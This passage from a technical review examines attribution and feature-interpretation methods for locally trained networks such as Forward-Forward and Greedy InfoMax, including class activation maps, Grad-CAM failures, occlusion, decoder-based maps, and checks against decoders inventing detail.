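After choosing a number to explain, the inspector has to trace it back to the image. Few studies have done this for locally trained networks, and most of them used handwritten digits. In every case the map also depends on something besides the layer being inspected, such as a classifier, a decoder or the layers below, so the inspector has to know how much that contributes to the map.

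### Class activation maps from a linear classifier

Scodellaro and colleagues made class activation maps for a Forward-Forward network with three convolutional layers. Hinton's ten label pixels don't suit such a network, because a small filter misses them at most of its positions. Each class instead has its own pattern of grey waves, which the program adds to the whole image. The maps take three steps:

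1. Train the convolutional layers with the goodness objective, and fit a linear classifier to the activations of the second and third layers.
2. Run an image through the network and record the feature maps.
3. Multiply every activation by the classifier's weight for the chosen class, and add up the products at each position.

For layer $\ell$ and class $c$, the map is

$$m_{\ell,c}(i,j)=\sum_k w^{c}_{\ell,k,i,j}\,A^{\ell,k}_{ij},$$

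where $A^{\ell,k}$ is the layer's $k$-th feature map. Unlike in the basic class activation map, every position is a separate input to the classifier, so the weights vary across the image. The entries of the two layers' maps add up to the class logit, apart from a constant, so the maps also show how much each layer contributes. Once the classifier exists, a map costs one forward pass.

In the map for a handwritten 1, the whole vertical stroke counts towards the class. For a 2, the important areas are the top, the bottom left and the bottom right. A backpropagation network relied on the same areas, but its highest scores were in different ones. For a 7, the second layer's map is stronger inside the horizontal bar, and the third layer's is stronger along the bar's edges. Each of these maps is for a single image and comes from a small network with 16 filters per layer, whereas the network that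 classified 99% of the test digits correctly had 128 per layer.

The maps of the 7 could mean that the two layers divide the work between them, but there are other explanations. Class activation maps rely on the assumption that each position in a feature map reflects the part of the image directly beneath it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) shows that this assumption fails in deeper networks. Even in the digit network, if the 5-by-5 filters move one pixel at a time, a position in the second layer depends on a 9-by-9 patch of the image and a position in the third layer on a 13-by-13 patch. A high score at the edge of the bar may therefore come from ink up to six pixels away.

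The linear classifier adds a further complication because it is a downstream component, and its weights on the second layer depend on what the third layer already provides. If both layers respond to the bar of the 7, many ways of splitting the weight between them fit the training data about equally well, and the maps differ between splits. Having more weights allows more such splits. If the feature maps keep the image's 28-by-28 size, the classifier has about 250,000 weights, compared with 320 for a classifier that uses averaged feature maps.

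Fitting a separate classifier to each layer removes this dependence. Unlike a joint classifier, it also makes it possible to map the second layer before the third exists. The label pattern in the input should stay the same across maps, because a Forward-Forward layer's activations change with it. Scodellaro and colleagues found that the choice of pattern matters a great deal on CIFAR-10, where simple waves shifted the maps towards the image borders.

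The same group has tried the approach on clinical images. Scodellaro (2024), in *Backpropagation vs. Forward-Forward*, compared the two training methods on muscle biopsies from patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The images came from multiphoton microscopy, which detects light from unstained tissue. Backpropagation reached 98% accuracy on the test images and Forward-Forward reached 91%. According to the class activation maps, the two networks used different image properties. Scodellaro reports validating these properties and combining them into an "attention metric", a single number for how strongly a biopsy shows signs of the disease. The full study appeared in *Computer Methods and Programs in Biomedicine* in 2025.

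Scodellaro proposes running both networks side by side in the clinic. That is reasonable if the Forward-Forward network finds real signs of disease that the other one misses. But it makes more than four times as many errors, which may account for some of the difference between the maps. Two networks trained by the same method from different random starts can also produce different maps. The difference between the methods must exceed this variation to count as an effect of Forward-Forward training.

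### Why Grad-CAM can go wrong at a hidden layer

Grad-CAM is an alternative that doesn't require a particular kind of classifier. But with an auxiliary classifier on averaged feature maps, it produces the ordinary class activation map with the negative values removed, as *Grad-CAM* (2016) points out.

The two methods give different maps when the weights vary with position, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has activations 1 and 3 at two positions, and the readout is twice the first activation. The gradients are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (1, 3). This map peaks at the second position, which has no effect on the readout. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, as Scodellaro and colleagues' formula does, gives the correct map, (2, 0).

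*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) proves that when a simple network with random weights can't use part of an image, the expected Grad-CAM score in that part is still positive. The same fault appeared in experiments on a realistic network trained on ImageNet, for every method tested except HiResCAM, which multiplies activations and gradients position by position.

A similar problem affects the network in *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment*. Each of its layers computes its own class scores,

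$$G_c=\sum_k M_{kc}\left[\beta\,\mathrm{mean}(A^k)+(1-\beta)\big(\max A^k-\min A^k\big)\right],$$

where $M$ is a learned matrix and $\beta$ sets the balance between average and extreme activations. The maximum contributes a gradient of $+1$ at one position and the minimum a gradient of $-1$ at another. Grad-CAM averages over positions, so the two cancel and the whole second term disappears from the map. The position-by-position product keeps it, as a high score at the strongest position of each feature map.

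Maps of this network also contain hardly any evidence against a class. Every entry of $M$ is positive because each filter's weights over the classes come from a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. Subtracting one class's map from another's recovers that evidence. To explain the finished network's prediction, the inspector adds up the layers' maps, weighting each map as the network weights that layer's score. These weights depend on each layer's loss on validation images and are available only after all the layers have been trained.

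Grad-CAM needs a grid of positions, which fully connected layers lack. Fabris, de Oliveira and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Forward-Forward Networks*, adapted it to a fully connected Forward-Forward network, but the resulting maps showed scattered pixels. They then tried convolution-like layers in which each position has its own filter, but the network reached only about 20% accuracy. They interpreted their failure as support for Hinton's warning that Forward-Forward does not work with shared filters. However, Scodellaro and colleagues' network shares its filters in the usual way and reached 99% accuracy, so the obstacle may have been the placement of the label.

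### Occlusion over a whole dataset

Bakhshi (2024), in *Novel Saliency Analysis for the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, used occlusion on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The method, Accuracy Differential Saliency, first measures the network's accuracy on a set of images. It then sets the pixels in a small window to zero, at the same position in every image, and measures accuracy again. The difference is the score for the pixel at the window's centre. Repeating this for all 784 positions completes the map.

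The map describes the whole network's behaviour over the whole dataset, but Bakhshi displays it on top of a sample image, which makes it look like an explanation of that image. A feature that always appears in the same place stands out on the map, while one that moves from image to image is spread thinly over it. Bakhshi gives neither the window size nor any numerical scores, so it is hard to reproduce the maps or judge how large the effects are.

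Bakhshi writes the label into the first ten pixels, as Hinton did, and describes a window that moves across the entire image, with no exception for those ten. If the program writes the candidate labels first and then applies the window, a window that covers all ten pixels makes the ten labelled copies of an image identical, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing. A smaller window erases only some of the labels, but is still likely to reduce accuracy on those classes. The top left corner then looks very important, although the original images have only black border there. An inspector who wants to know which parts of the image matter should apply the window first and then write the labels, which gives the corner a score of zero.

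Filling the window with zeros also misses any evidence that empty areas provide. Zero is the background colour in these datasets, so covering an empty area changes nothing and its score is always zero. Fabris and colleagues applied Expected Gradients to their Forward-Forward network. This method compares an image with other images from the dataset instead of with a black one. They found that the gaps in the outline of a 3 counted in favour of the class, presumably because ink there would make it look like an 8.

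Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when a prediction does. A window that makes the network much less certain about every image without changing any prediction scores zero. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 test images, 784 positions and ten candidate labels, one map requires about 78 million forward passes, which is practical only because the network is so small.

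The method is easy to adapt to one layer and one image by keeping the window and replacing accuracy with $\Delta G$, the layer's difference in goodness between two labels. This takes 1,568 forward passes plus two for the uncovered image, and needs none of the later layers. The dataset version also works for a single layer if that layer's goodness alone decides the prediction. It then shows which positions the layer relies on across the dataset, which helps find marks that always appear in the same corner.

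### Moving a representation towards a class

Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied spiking networks, whose neurons emit brief pulses instead of continuous values. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training has to use a smooth approximation. Their attribution method never differentiates the spiking network. It looks for the changes that would make an image's representation resemble those of a chosen class $c$:

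1. Store the first layer's representations of training images from class $c$ with the correct label, and discard the least active fifth. Call the remaining set $\mathcal Z_c$.
2. Train a decoder $D$ to reconstruct correctly labelled training images from their representations.
3. Start with the layer's representation $z$ of the image $x$ under inspection, paired with label $c$. Adjust $z$ by gradient descent to reduce
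$$\lVert D(z)-x\rVert_2+\alpha\min_{z'\in\mathcal Z_c} d(z,z').$$
4. Decode the final $z$ and subtract the result from the image. The map is $x-D(z)$.

The first term keeps the decoded image close to the original, and the second pulls $z$ towards the nearest stored example of the class. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and $d$ is a distance such as the sum of absolute differences. Positive values in the map mark things that are present in the image but unusual for the class. Negative values mark things that are missing, which none of the previous maps show directly.

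Terres-Escudero and colleagues tested the method on altered images from MNIST and from KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters. They altered the images by adding a 5-by-5 square near a corner, random noise, or a stripe three pixels wide, or by removing a stripe of the same width. In the maps for MNIST digits, the square and the added stripe were strongly positive, and the removed stripe was negative. The decoded images were free of noise, but every map showed faint distortions along the edges of the digit. On KMNIST, the square and the stripes were still visible, but the reconstructions were blurred, and one heavily altered character lost its upper stroke. The networks were also less accurate on KMNIST, reaching at most 86%, compared with 93% on MNIST.

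The published evidence consists of eight maps, one for each kind of alteration in each dataset. Terres-Escudero and colleagues drew images at random, then kept those that showed the method's behaviour most clearly. They also tuned $\alpha$ by hand in each experiment to get the best map. The results show that the method can find a known artefact, but not how often it would find one that nobody had planted.

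The map depends heavily on the decoder. The Forward-Forward layer is not used once step 3 begins, so gradient descent can move $z$ anywhere, including to vectors that the layer would not produce for any image. The layer affects the map only through the starting point, the stored examples and the decoder's training data.

The map depends heavily on the choice of $\alpha$. The decoder is a single layer that turns 1,400 numbers into 784 pixels, so if $\alpha$ is zero, gradient descent can probably find a $z$ that reproduces almost any image, including the square, and the map is nearly blank. If $\alpha$ is very large, $z$ moves to a stored example, and the map becomes the difference between the image and a reconstruction of one training digit. Useful maps require a value between these extremes, which can't be determined from the image alone.

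A simple check is to decode the starting point $z_0$ before any adjustment. If the square is already missing from $D(z_0)$, the search for a typical member of the class did not remove it. Either the layer failed to encode the square, or the decoder, trained only on normal digits, could not draw it. The map $D(z_0)-D(z)$ shows only the effect of the search, and much of the reconstruction error along the edges should cancel out. Repeating the procedure on a layer with random weights is also useful. If the map looks the same, it depends little on what the layer learned.

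The method needs a decoder for each layer and a separate optimisation for each image. It also takes a lot of memory when there are many classes, as Terres-Escudero and colleagues acknowledge, because each class needs its own large set of stored representations. They used the first layer because its reconstructions were the most accurate, so the method may be less useful in later layers.

### Gradients from an auxiliary classifier

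Bakhshi used occlusion because Forward-Forward training has no backpropagation through the whole network. Gradient maps are still possible if the neurons have continuous outputs. Fabris and colleagues computed Expected Gradients with only minor changes to their Forward-Forward network, mainly in how it handled batches.

For fully connected ReLU layers without normalisation, the gradient of an auxiliary classifier's logit with respect to the image is

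$$\nabla_x\, g_{\ell,c}=W_1^\top S_1\,W_2^\top S_2\cdots W_\ell^\top S_\ell\, m_c.$$

Here $m_c$ is the column of the auxiliary matrix $M_\ell$ for class $c$, and $S_j$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer $j$ and a 0 for each silent one. The right-hand side can be computed as soon as layer $\ell$ is available, but the gradient of the finished network's output with respect to this layer also requires the layers above.

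To make the map, the inspector freezes the weights, runs the image through the network up to layer $\ell$, and runs one backward pass from the logit. The code must not detach the activations during this run, because the gradient would then stop at the input of layer $\ell$ and never reach the pixels. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives the usual map. If the network normalises activations between layers, the inspector can hold the divisor constant. An auxiliary classifier with hidden layers adds further factors to the formula, so the map then partly reflects those layers.

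One can also stop the backward pass at the input of layer $\ell$. The resulting map scores the features of the layer below and shows which of them layer $\ell$ uses. A map that extends to the image reflects the combined effect of layer $\ell$ and all the layers below it. In a network trained in blocks, the natural stopping point is the input of the block.

Maps that stop at a hidden layer can be easier to read than maps of the pixels. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) made both kinds for a network that finds tumours in tissue samples. The pixel map showed mostly edges and noise. At the first hidden stage, after the noise treatment described below, individual cell nuclei stood out. Structures made up of many cells also stood out at later stages. Like class activation maps, these maps rely on hidden activations staying near the matching part of the image.

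The noise in these maps takes the form of a checkerboard, which Herdt and colleagues trace to strided convolutions. These shrink the feature maps by moving the filter two positions at a time. With a 2-by-2 filter, each input position then meets only one of the four weights. In their example, the filter is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the input is a 16-by-16 grid of ones. In every 2-by-2 square, the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three positions and −1 at the fourth, even though the input is the same everywhere. A 3-by-3 filter doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring positions still meet different numbers of weights (one, two or four).

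Herdt and colleagues tried three fixes. The first replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them, and trains this replacement to give the same output. The second changes only the backward pass, averaging four copies of the gradient shifted by up to one position in each direction. The third makes a similar change to the forward pass, averaging the outputs for four shifted inputs. They measured noise by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions.

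| Fix | Noise reduction in gradient maps | Accuracy, ResNet-34 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.29% | 76.15% |
| Replacement convolutions | 12.6% | 73.12% | 76.05% |
| Averaged backward pass | 19.5% | 73.29% | 76.15% |
| Averaged forward pass | 21.8% | 53.25% | 73.00% |

The smoothest maps thus come from a network that no longer behaves like the original. Smoother maps were also not always more faithful. In a test that deletes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, all three fixes did worse than the untreated maps, by 12%, 16% and 44% in the order of the table. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may depend on some positions more than others because of the stride. If so, part of the checkerboard correctly describes the network, and removing it makes the map easier to read but less accurate.

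They recommend trying the averaged backward pass first, because it requires no training, and fitting the replacement convolutions only if the maps turn out to be useful. They trained all their networks end to end, so the size of the effect in locally trained networks is unknown, but the cause is the same. The replacement convolutions suit local training because each one only has to match the output of the layer it replaces, so an inspector can fit it before the later layers exist. A designer who plans to inspect a network can also avoid the problem by shrinking the feature maps with average pooling, as the residual version of the forward-only network with learned channel assignments does. Average pooling over non-overlapping squares gives every position the same weight.

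### Which procedure to use

For a convolutional layer with an auxiliary classifier, the best starting point is to multiply activation by gradient at each position of the layer's feature maps. This takes almost no computation and also works for Forward-Forward networks that have class scores at each layer. If the map is too coarse, one can continue the backward pass to the image.

In a fully connected layer, gradient times input is the first choice, with the logit or $\Delta G$ as the quantity to explain. Occluding a few of the highest-scoring patches is a quick check on the result. For small images, occluding every position is practical and avoids the problems with gradients, provided the program writes the label last and uses more than one fill value.

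For convolutional Forward-Forward layers with the label in the input, a map of $\Delta G$ explains the layer's own objective, while a linear classifier fitted to that layer alone shows what class information the layer contains. The joint classifier that Scodellaro and colleagues used is better suited to explaining the finished network's predictions.

Occlusion is the first method to try for spiking networks and others whose neurons have no useful gradient. The decoder method is worth the extra effort for finding what an image lacks or contains compared with normal examples of its class, for instance when a layer responds unexpectedly to a damaged scan. The decoded starting point should always accompany the map.

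## Finding out what individual units and directions encode

An attribution map shows which parts of an input a layer responds to, but not what feature it detects there. A high score on the horizontal bar of a 7 could come from a unit that detects horizontal lines, or from one that detects any bright patch of that size. Telling these apart requires studying the layer's units over many inputs. When no single unit tracks a concept, a weighted sum of the units' activations, $v^\top a_\ell(x)$, may still track it. The weights $v$ define a direction in the layer's activation space.

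### Searching for the input that excites a unit most

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation for networks that learn one layer at a time. It used stacks of denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy, and deep belief networks, in which each layer learns a probability model of the activations below it. Its pictures for handwritten digits show what local training alone had produced, because they were made before any fine-tuning.

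The method looks for the input of a fixed length $\rho$ that gives unit $j$ its highest value:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} z_{\ell,j}(x),$$

where $z_{\ell,j}$ is the unit's value before the nonlinearity. Without the limit on length, the search could keep raising the value just by brightening the image. In the first layer, the answer is the unit's own weight vector, rescaled to length $\rho$. Deeper layers need a search:

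1. Fill an image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of $z_{\ell,j}$ with respect to the pixels, and move the image a step in that direction.
3. Rescale the image to the average length of the training images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the value stops rising.

Erhan and colleagues ran this search from nine random starts per unit and kept the image with the highest value. The search uses only the layers up to $\ell$, so it can be run as soon as layer $\ell$ has finished training. Replacing $z_{\ell,j}$ with $v^\top a_\ell$ gives the preferred input of the direction $v$.

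The patterns became more complex with depth. On small patches of natural photographs, first-layer units in the autoencoders responded most strongly to edges, and some units in the second and third layers responded most strongly to corners. On digits, some third-layer patterns looked like rough digits. The first-layer weights of the deep belief network trained on photographs lacked the clean edge shapes of the autoencoder's, and Erhan and colleagues remark that they might have dismissed the network for that reason. But its second layer contained edge and grating detectors, so odd-looking first-layer weights are a weak reason to retrain a layer.

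Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, and a pattern that excited one unit usually excited the others much less. This held for digits and for 12-by-12 patches of photographs. The starts no longer agreed on 20-by-20 patches, which Erhan and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the images. A single picture can then be misleading, because the unit may respond just as strongly to something different. In *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues address this by searching for a batch of images at once, rewarding images that excite the unit and differ from each other.

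Later work also made the pictures easier to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added penalties that favour natural-looking images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* searched through the inputs of an image generator, which gave pictures that look almost real, but some of what the inspector sees then comes from the generator. Erhan and colleagues had already had a similar problem with a deep belief network. When they fixed a unit at 1 and let the rest of the model generate images to match, the results looked like whole digits. Activation maximisation gave parts of digits, which may describe the unit more accurately.

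In a Forward-Forward network, it is better to set the label pixels to one label, run the search on the remaining pixels, and repeat for other labels. Otherwise, the search would change the label pixels along with the rest of the image and might produce a mixture of labels that never occurs in training.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Looking at pictures takes a long time when there are hundreds of units, and the results depend on the inspector's judgement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of convolutional units. It used images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges its feature map to the size of the image, and marks the region above that level. A concept's score is the area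 where this region overlaps the labelled region, divided by the area covered by at least one of them, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

This method needs only forward passes, so it suits a locally trained layer. However, a unit that responds to something missing from the list of concepts gets no useful name, and this matters most in early layers. In a scene-recognition network, raters accepted the automatic name for 71% of the human-interpretable units in the fifth convolutional layer, but only 37% of those in the first.

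Bau and colleagues also found that, in one network, single units matched concepts far better than arbitrary directions did. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

Some local objectives give no reason to expect concepts to line up with individual units. Greedy InfoMax scores pairs of representations with a function of the form $z^\top B z'$. If a module's outputs don't pass through a ReLU, rotating them all by a matrix $Q$ and replacing $B$ with $QBQ^\top$ leaves every pair's score unchanged. The loss is therefore the same whether a concept lies along one unit or across all of them, so looking for directions makes more sense than labeling individual units.

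### Class-specific units in Forward-Forward networks

Units in Forward-Forward networks often respond to particular classes. Tosato et al. (2025), in *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, found that each category activates its own small group of units, which they call an ensemble, while the rest of the layer is almost inactive. They compare these ensembles with groups of neurons that respond together in sensory areas of the brain.

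A simple way for an inspector to look for the ensemble of class $c$ is to average each unit's activation over the images of that class, then keep the units whose average is more than twice the mean of the others. With $\bar a_j^{\,c}$ for unit $j$'s average and $d$ for the number of units, the condition is

$$\bar a_j^{\,c} > \frac{2}{d-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\bar a_k^{\,c}.$$

The rule compares a unit's response to a class with other units' responses to that class, not with the unit's own responses to other classes. A unit that averages 6 for every digit, in a layer where the others average 1, would therefore join all ten ensembles. Membership alone doesn't show that a unit is class-specific, so an inspector should also check how much the ensembles overlap. The goodness objective permits heavy overlap because a layer only has to be active for correctly labelled images, whatever their class.

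Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation did not usually show the same sparse pattern, but it did appear when Tosato et al. used backpropagation to train a network on the goodness objective. This suggests that the objective matters more than the absence of a backward pass, much as Gong and colleagues found for accuracy. Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee separate groups, because a network could activate only a few units for each image and still use the same few for several classes.

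### Why the activations become sparse

Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, offers a partial explanation. Yang measures the sparsity of an activation vector $h$ with $n$ entries by

$$S(h)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert h\rVert_1/\lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the vector's length. The score is 1 if a single unit is active and 0 if all units are equally active. With 2,000 units, 20 equally active ones give 0.92. A layer with random weights already scores about 0.45, because ReLU silences roughly half its units, so moderate scores are not evidence of learning.

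Sparsity rises whenever an update shrinks the sum of the activations by a larger fraction than it shrinks the length. Consider first an update that only lowers goodness. For image $i$, it changes the activations to

$$h_i' = h_i-2\eta\sum_k \cos(x_k,x_i)\,(h_k\odot m_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $k$ runs over the batch, and $m_i$ removes the units that are silent for image $i$. If the batch held only image $i$, every unit would shrink by the same proportion and sparsity would stay the same. Other images spread the reduction more evenly over the active units, so weakly active units lose a larger share. Subtracting 0.5 from both entries of (3, 1), for example, raises the score from 0.36 to 0.57.

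Yang's first theorem gives the exact condition under which this update makes an image's activations sparser. At random initial weights, 59,993 of the 60,000 MNIST training images met this condition. The second theorem covers the full algorithm, where negative examples reduce the activations and positive examples increase them. During five epochs of training, activations usually became sparser for more than half of the examples in each batch, whether positive or negative. The theorem predicted this trend but not the exact proportions.

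The theory assumes a single, extremely wide ReLU layer with random weights and very small steps. It gives a condition for one update but doesn't explain why most images satisfy it. *A Contrastive Symmetric Forward-Forward Algorithm (SFFA) for Continual Learning Tasks* (2024) cites Yang for a proof that such networks usually converge to sparse representations, which is more than the theorems establish. The same paper reports that Forward-Forward networks used all their units about equally over the dataset, even though each image activated only a few. In the paper's own variant, a few units accounted for almost all the activity. Someone inspecting an ordinary Forward-Forward layer can therefore study one class through a small group of units, but can't ignore the rest of the layer.

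### From a class to a visual feature

Knowing that a unit responds to 7s does not reveal which visual feature drives it. In these networks the label is part of the input, so a unit connected only to the label pixel for 7 would look perfectly class-specific on correctly labelled images without responding to the digit at all. Deliberately wrong labels separate the possibilities:

| What drives the unit | 7 labelled 7 | 7 labelled 3 | 3 labelled 7 |
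|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Active | Silent | Active |
| The image | Active | Active | Silent |
| A match between the two | Active | Silent | Silent |

A unit that depends on the image may respond to the top bar, the slanted stroke or the lack of a closed loop. An attribution map of the unit narrows down these candidates, and editing the image tests the ones that remain. If the unit stays active after the bar is removed, the bar isn't necessary for its activation.

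Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, aim for units that each respond to one recognisable concept. They train a three-layer Forward-Forward module on image representations from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. A positive example is the sum of two representations from the same broad class, and a negative example is the sum of two from different classes. Each class has a separate group of units in every layer, so a unit that only marked its class would be no different from the others in its group. Tang and colleagues therefore expect units to pick up finer distinctions within the class.

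To name each unit, a language model captioned the 20 images that activated it most and proposed one explanation for them. Two language models then judged whether the explanation fitted each caption. Across 430 units, they judged that it fitted about 83% of the time. In the examples shown, first-layer units responded to specific objects such as eggnog, second-layer units to functional groups such as chains and padlocks, and third-layer units to background features such as water.

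These scores are probably higher than a typical unit's, because Tang and colleagues ranked the units by how similar their top images were and scored only the highest-ranked ones. They also tested each explanation on the same 20 images it was based on, so the score doesn't show whether the unit is inactive when the concept is absent. A better test would use new images, half with the concept and half without, and include randomly chosen units. The evidence that abstraction increases with depth comes from selected examples.

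### Smooth InfoMax and changing one dimension at a time

An alternative to studying a finished layer as it is would be to train it so that its units are easier to study. Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024), in *Smooth InfoMax*, do this for the modules of Greedy InfoMax, which learn to pick out the true continuation of a sound from decoys. In their version, a module outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for every dimension $j$, then draws its representation at random:

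$$z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\epsilon_j,\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The loss adds a penalty to the usual contrastive term:

$$L=L_{\text{contrastive}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right).$$

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, the standard normal distribution. A dimension with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 adds 2 to the penalty, and one with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.1 adds about 1.8. The penalty therefore grows when the module places a sound far from the centre or encodes it very precisely. The contrastive term counteracts the penalty, because a module that gave every sound the same distribution could not identify the continuation. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and training remains local to each module.

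After training, a separate decoder learns to reconstruct the sound from one module's frozen output. An inspector can then encode a sound, set one dimension to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn while keeping the others fixed, and listen to the decoded results, a method called latent traversal. If only the vowel changes, the dimension is probably related to vowels. The penalty helps because it lets the inspector know which values are typical. In an ordinary Greedy InfoMax module, a value of 2 might be common for one dimension and far outside the usual range for another.

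Traversal works well only if small changes in the representation produce small changes in the sound and there are no gaps between the regions that real sounds occupy. Denoodt and colleagues conjecture that both properties hold and argue for them informally. Their evidence is encouraging but limited. They blended the representations of two nonsense words, "bidi" and "baga", and the decoded sound changed smoothly from one to the other. They also plotted the values of selected dimensions, which followed the expected bell curve. But there can still be large gaps between the regions that real sounds occupy even if each dimension follows a bell curve.

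The penalty lowers accuracy somewhat. Denoodt and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the frozen networks. They used an artificial set of 851 recordings of simple syllables for the first two tasks and 100 hours of read English from LibriSpeech for the others. Phones are individual speech sounds.

| Accuracy (%) | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 95.2 | 92.6 | 32.4 |
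| Syllables | 50.0 | 44.5 | 9.9 |
| Phones | 61.8 | 60.2 | 27.6 |
| Speakers | 98.6 | 96.0 | 1.9 |

These losses are small for the complete network but much larger for the first module. A classifier on the first module's output identified 88.3% of speakers with Greedy InfoMax and only 68.4% with Smooth InfoMax. For vowels, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 87.5%. Someone who inspects the first module before training the next would therefore see a representation that is easier to explore but gives a classifier noticeably less usable information.

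Denoodt and colleagues also measured how many dimensions it takes to turn one sound into another. They encoded a starting sound and a target, copied the $N$ dimensions that differed most from the target into the start, and decoded the result. The remaining error is

$$\delta_N=\frac{\lvert D(z_{\text{target}})-D(z_N)\rvert}{\lvert D(z_{\text{target}})-D(z_{\text{start}})\rvert},$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $z_N$ is the partly copied representation, and the bars stand for the mean absolute difference. It is 1 if copying has no effect and 0 if it produces the decoded target. (The paper prints a different denominator, which would be zero when copying has no effect, so the formula here follows the range that the paper gives.)

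| Remaining error (%) | 8 of 512 copied | 64 copied | 256 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables, module 1: Greedy | 97.6 | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| Syllables, module 1: Smooth | 37.4 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| Syllables, module 3: Greedy | 96.6 | 81.1 | 31.8 |
| Syllables, module 3: Smooth | 77.6 | 28.0 | 7.7 |
| LibriSpeech, module 3: Greedy | 85.1 | 65.7 | 36.0 |
| LibriSpeech, module 3: Smooth | 75.5 | 52.0 | 23.4 |

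On the artificial recordings, Smooth InfoMax needs about 64 dimensions to do what Greedy InfoMax does with 256. On real speech, it needs roughly half as many dimensions as Greedy InfoMax.

A compact representation is easier to inspect, but the measure doesn't show that each dimension has one meaning. Forty dimensions that each mixed vowel and speaker could also give a low error. The choice of dimensions changes with each pair of sounds and depends on raw differences, which favours a network whose dimensions all have the same scale. The measure also compares decoded sounds with each other, not with the original recordings, so it can't detect information that the decoder gets wrong in both.

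### When the decoder fills in missing detail

That last problem occurred when Denoodt and colleagues decoded real recordings. The vowels were consistently right, but the consonants were often unclear or wrong. This fits the low accuracy on syllables and suggests that the modules had kept little information about consonants. Wrong consonants are easy to notice by comparing the output with the original. A plausible detail that happens to be correct is more misleading, because the inspector may credit the layer with information that came from the decoder.

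A decoder learns both how to read the layer and what its training data usually look like. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes the latter as an implicit model of natural images. Under squared error, the best decoder outputs the average of all the inputs that share a representation. Suppose that 90% of the pneumonia scans among the first section's chest X-rays carry the scanner's mark. If a layer encodes pneumonia but nothing about the corner, the decoder still does best by drawing the mark at 90% of its brightness. Moving along the pneumonia direction would then make a mark appear, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the layer had encoded it.

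Brain research provides an example with much more powerful decoders. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined systems that use an image generator to turn brain scans into pictures. They shuffled the values of each point in the scans separately across the test images, which destroyed the link between scan and picture. They still got convincing results when they generated five images per scan and kept the best, as an earlier study had done. On a dataset with no overlap between training and test categories, the systems produced realistic but often wrong pictures, and even reconstructed simple geometric shapes as realistic scenes or objects unlike the originals.

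Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the general point as a ratio. A convincing output is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely when the information is present than when it is absent:

$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{absent})}.$$

If the probability of a convincing result is 0.9 when there is something to find and 0.02 when there isn't, the ratio is 45. If the inspector makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best, the second probability rises to 33%, and the ratio can't exceed about 3. Sharper pictures don't raise the ratio, because the decoder adds the sharpness. The same applies to the decoder maps from Terres-Escudero and colleagues, who selected their clearest examples.

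The shuffling test also works on a hidden layer. The inspector shuffles each unit's activations separately across images, so that every unit keeps its usual range of values but the combinations no longer belong to any image. If the decoder still draws a detail clearly, it can produce that detail without information from the layer. The inspector should use the same rule to choose examples from the shuffled and unshuffled activations, or show all of them.

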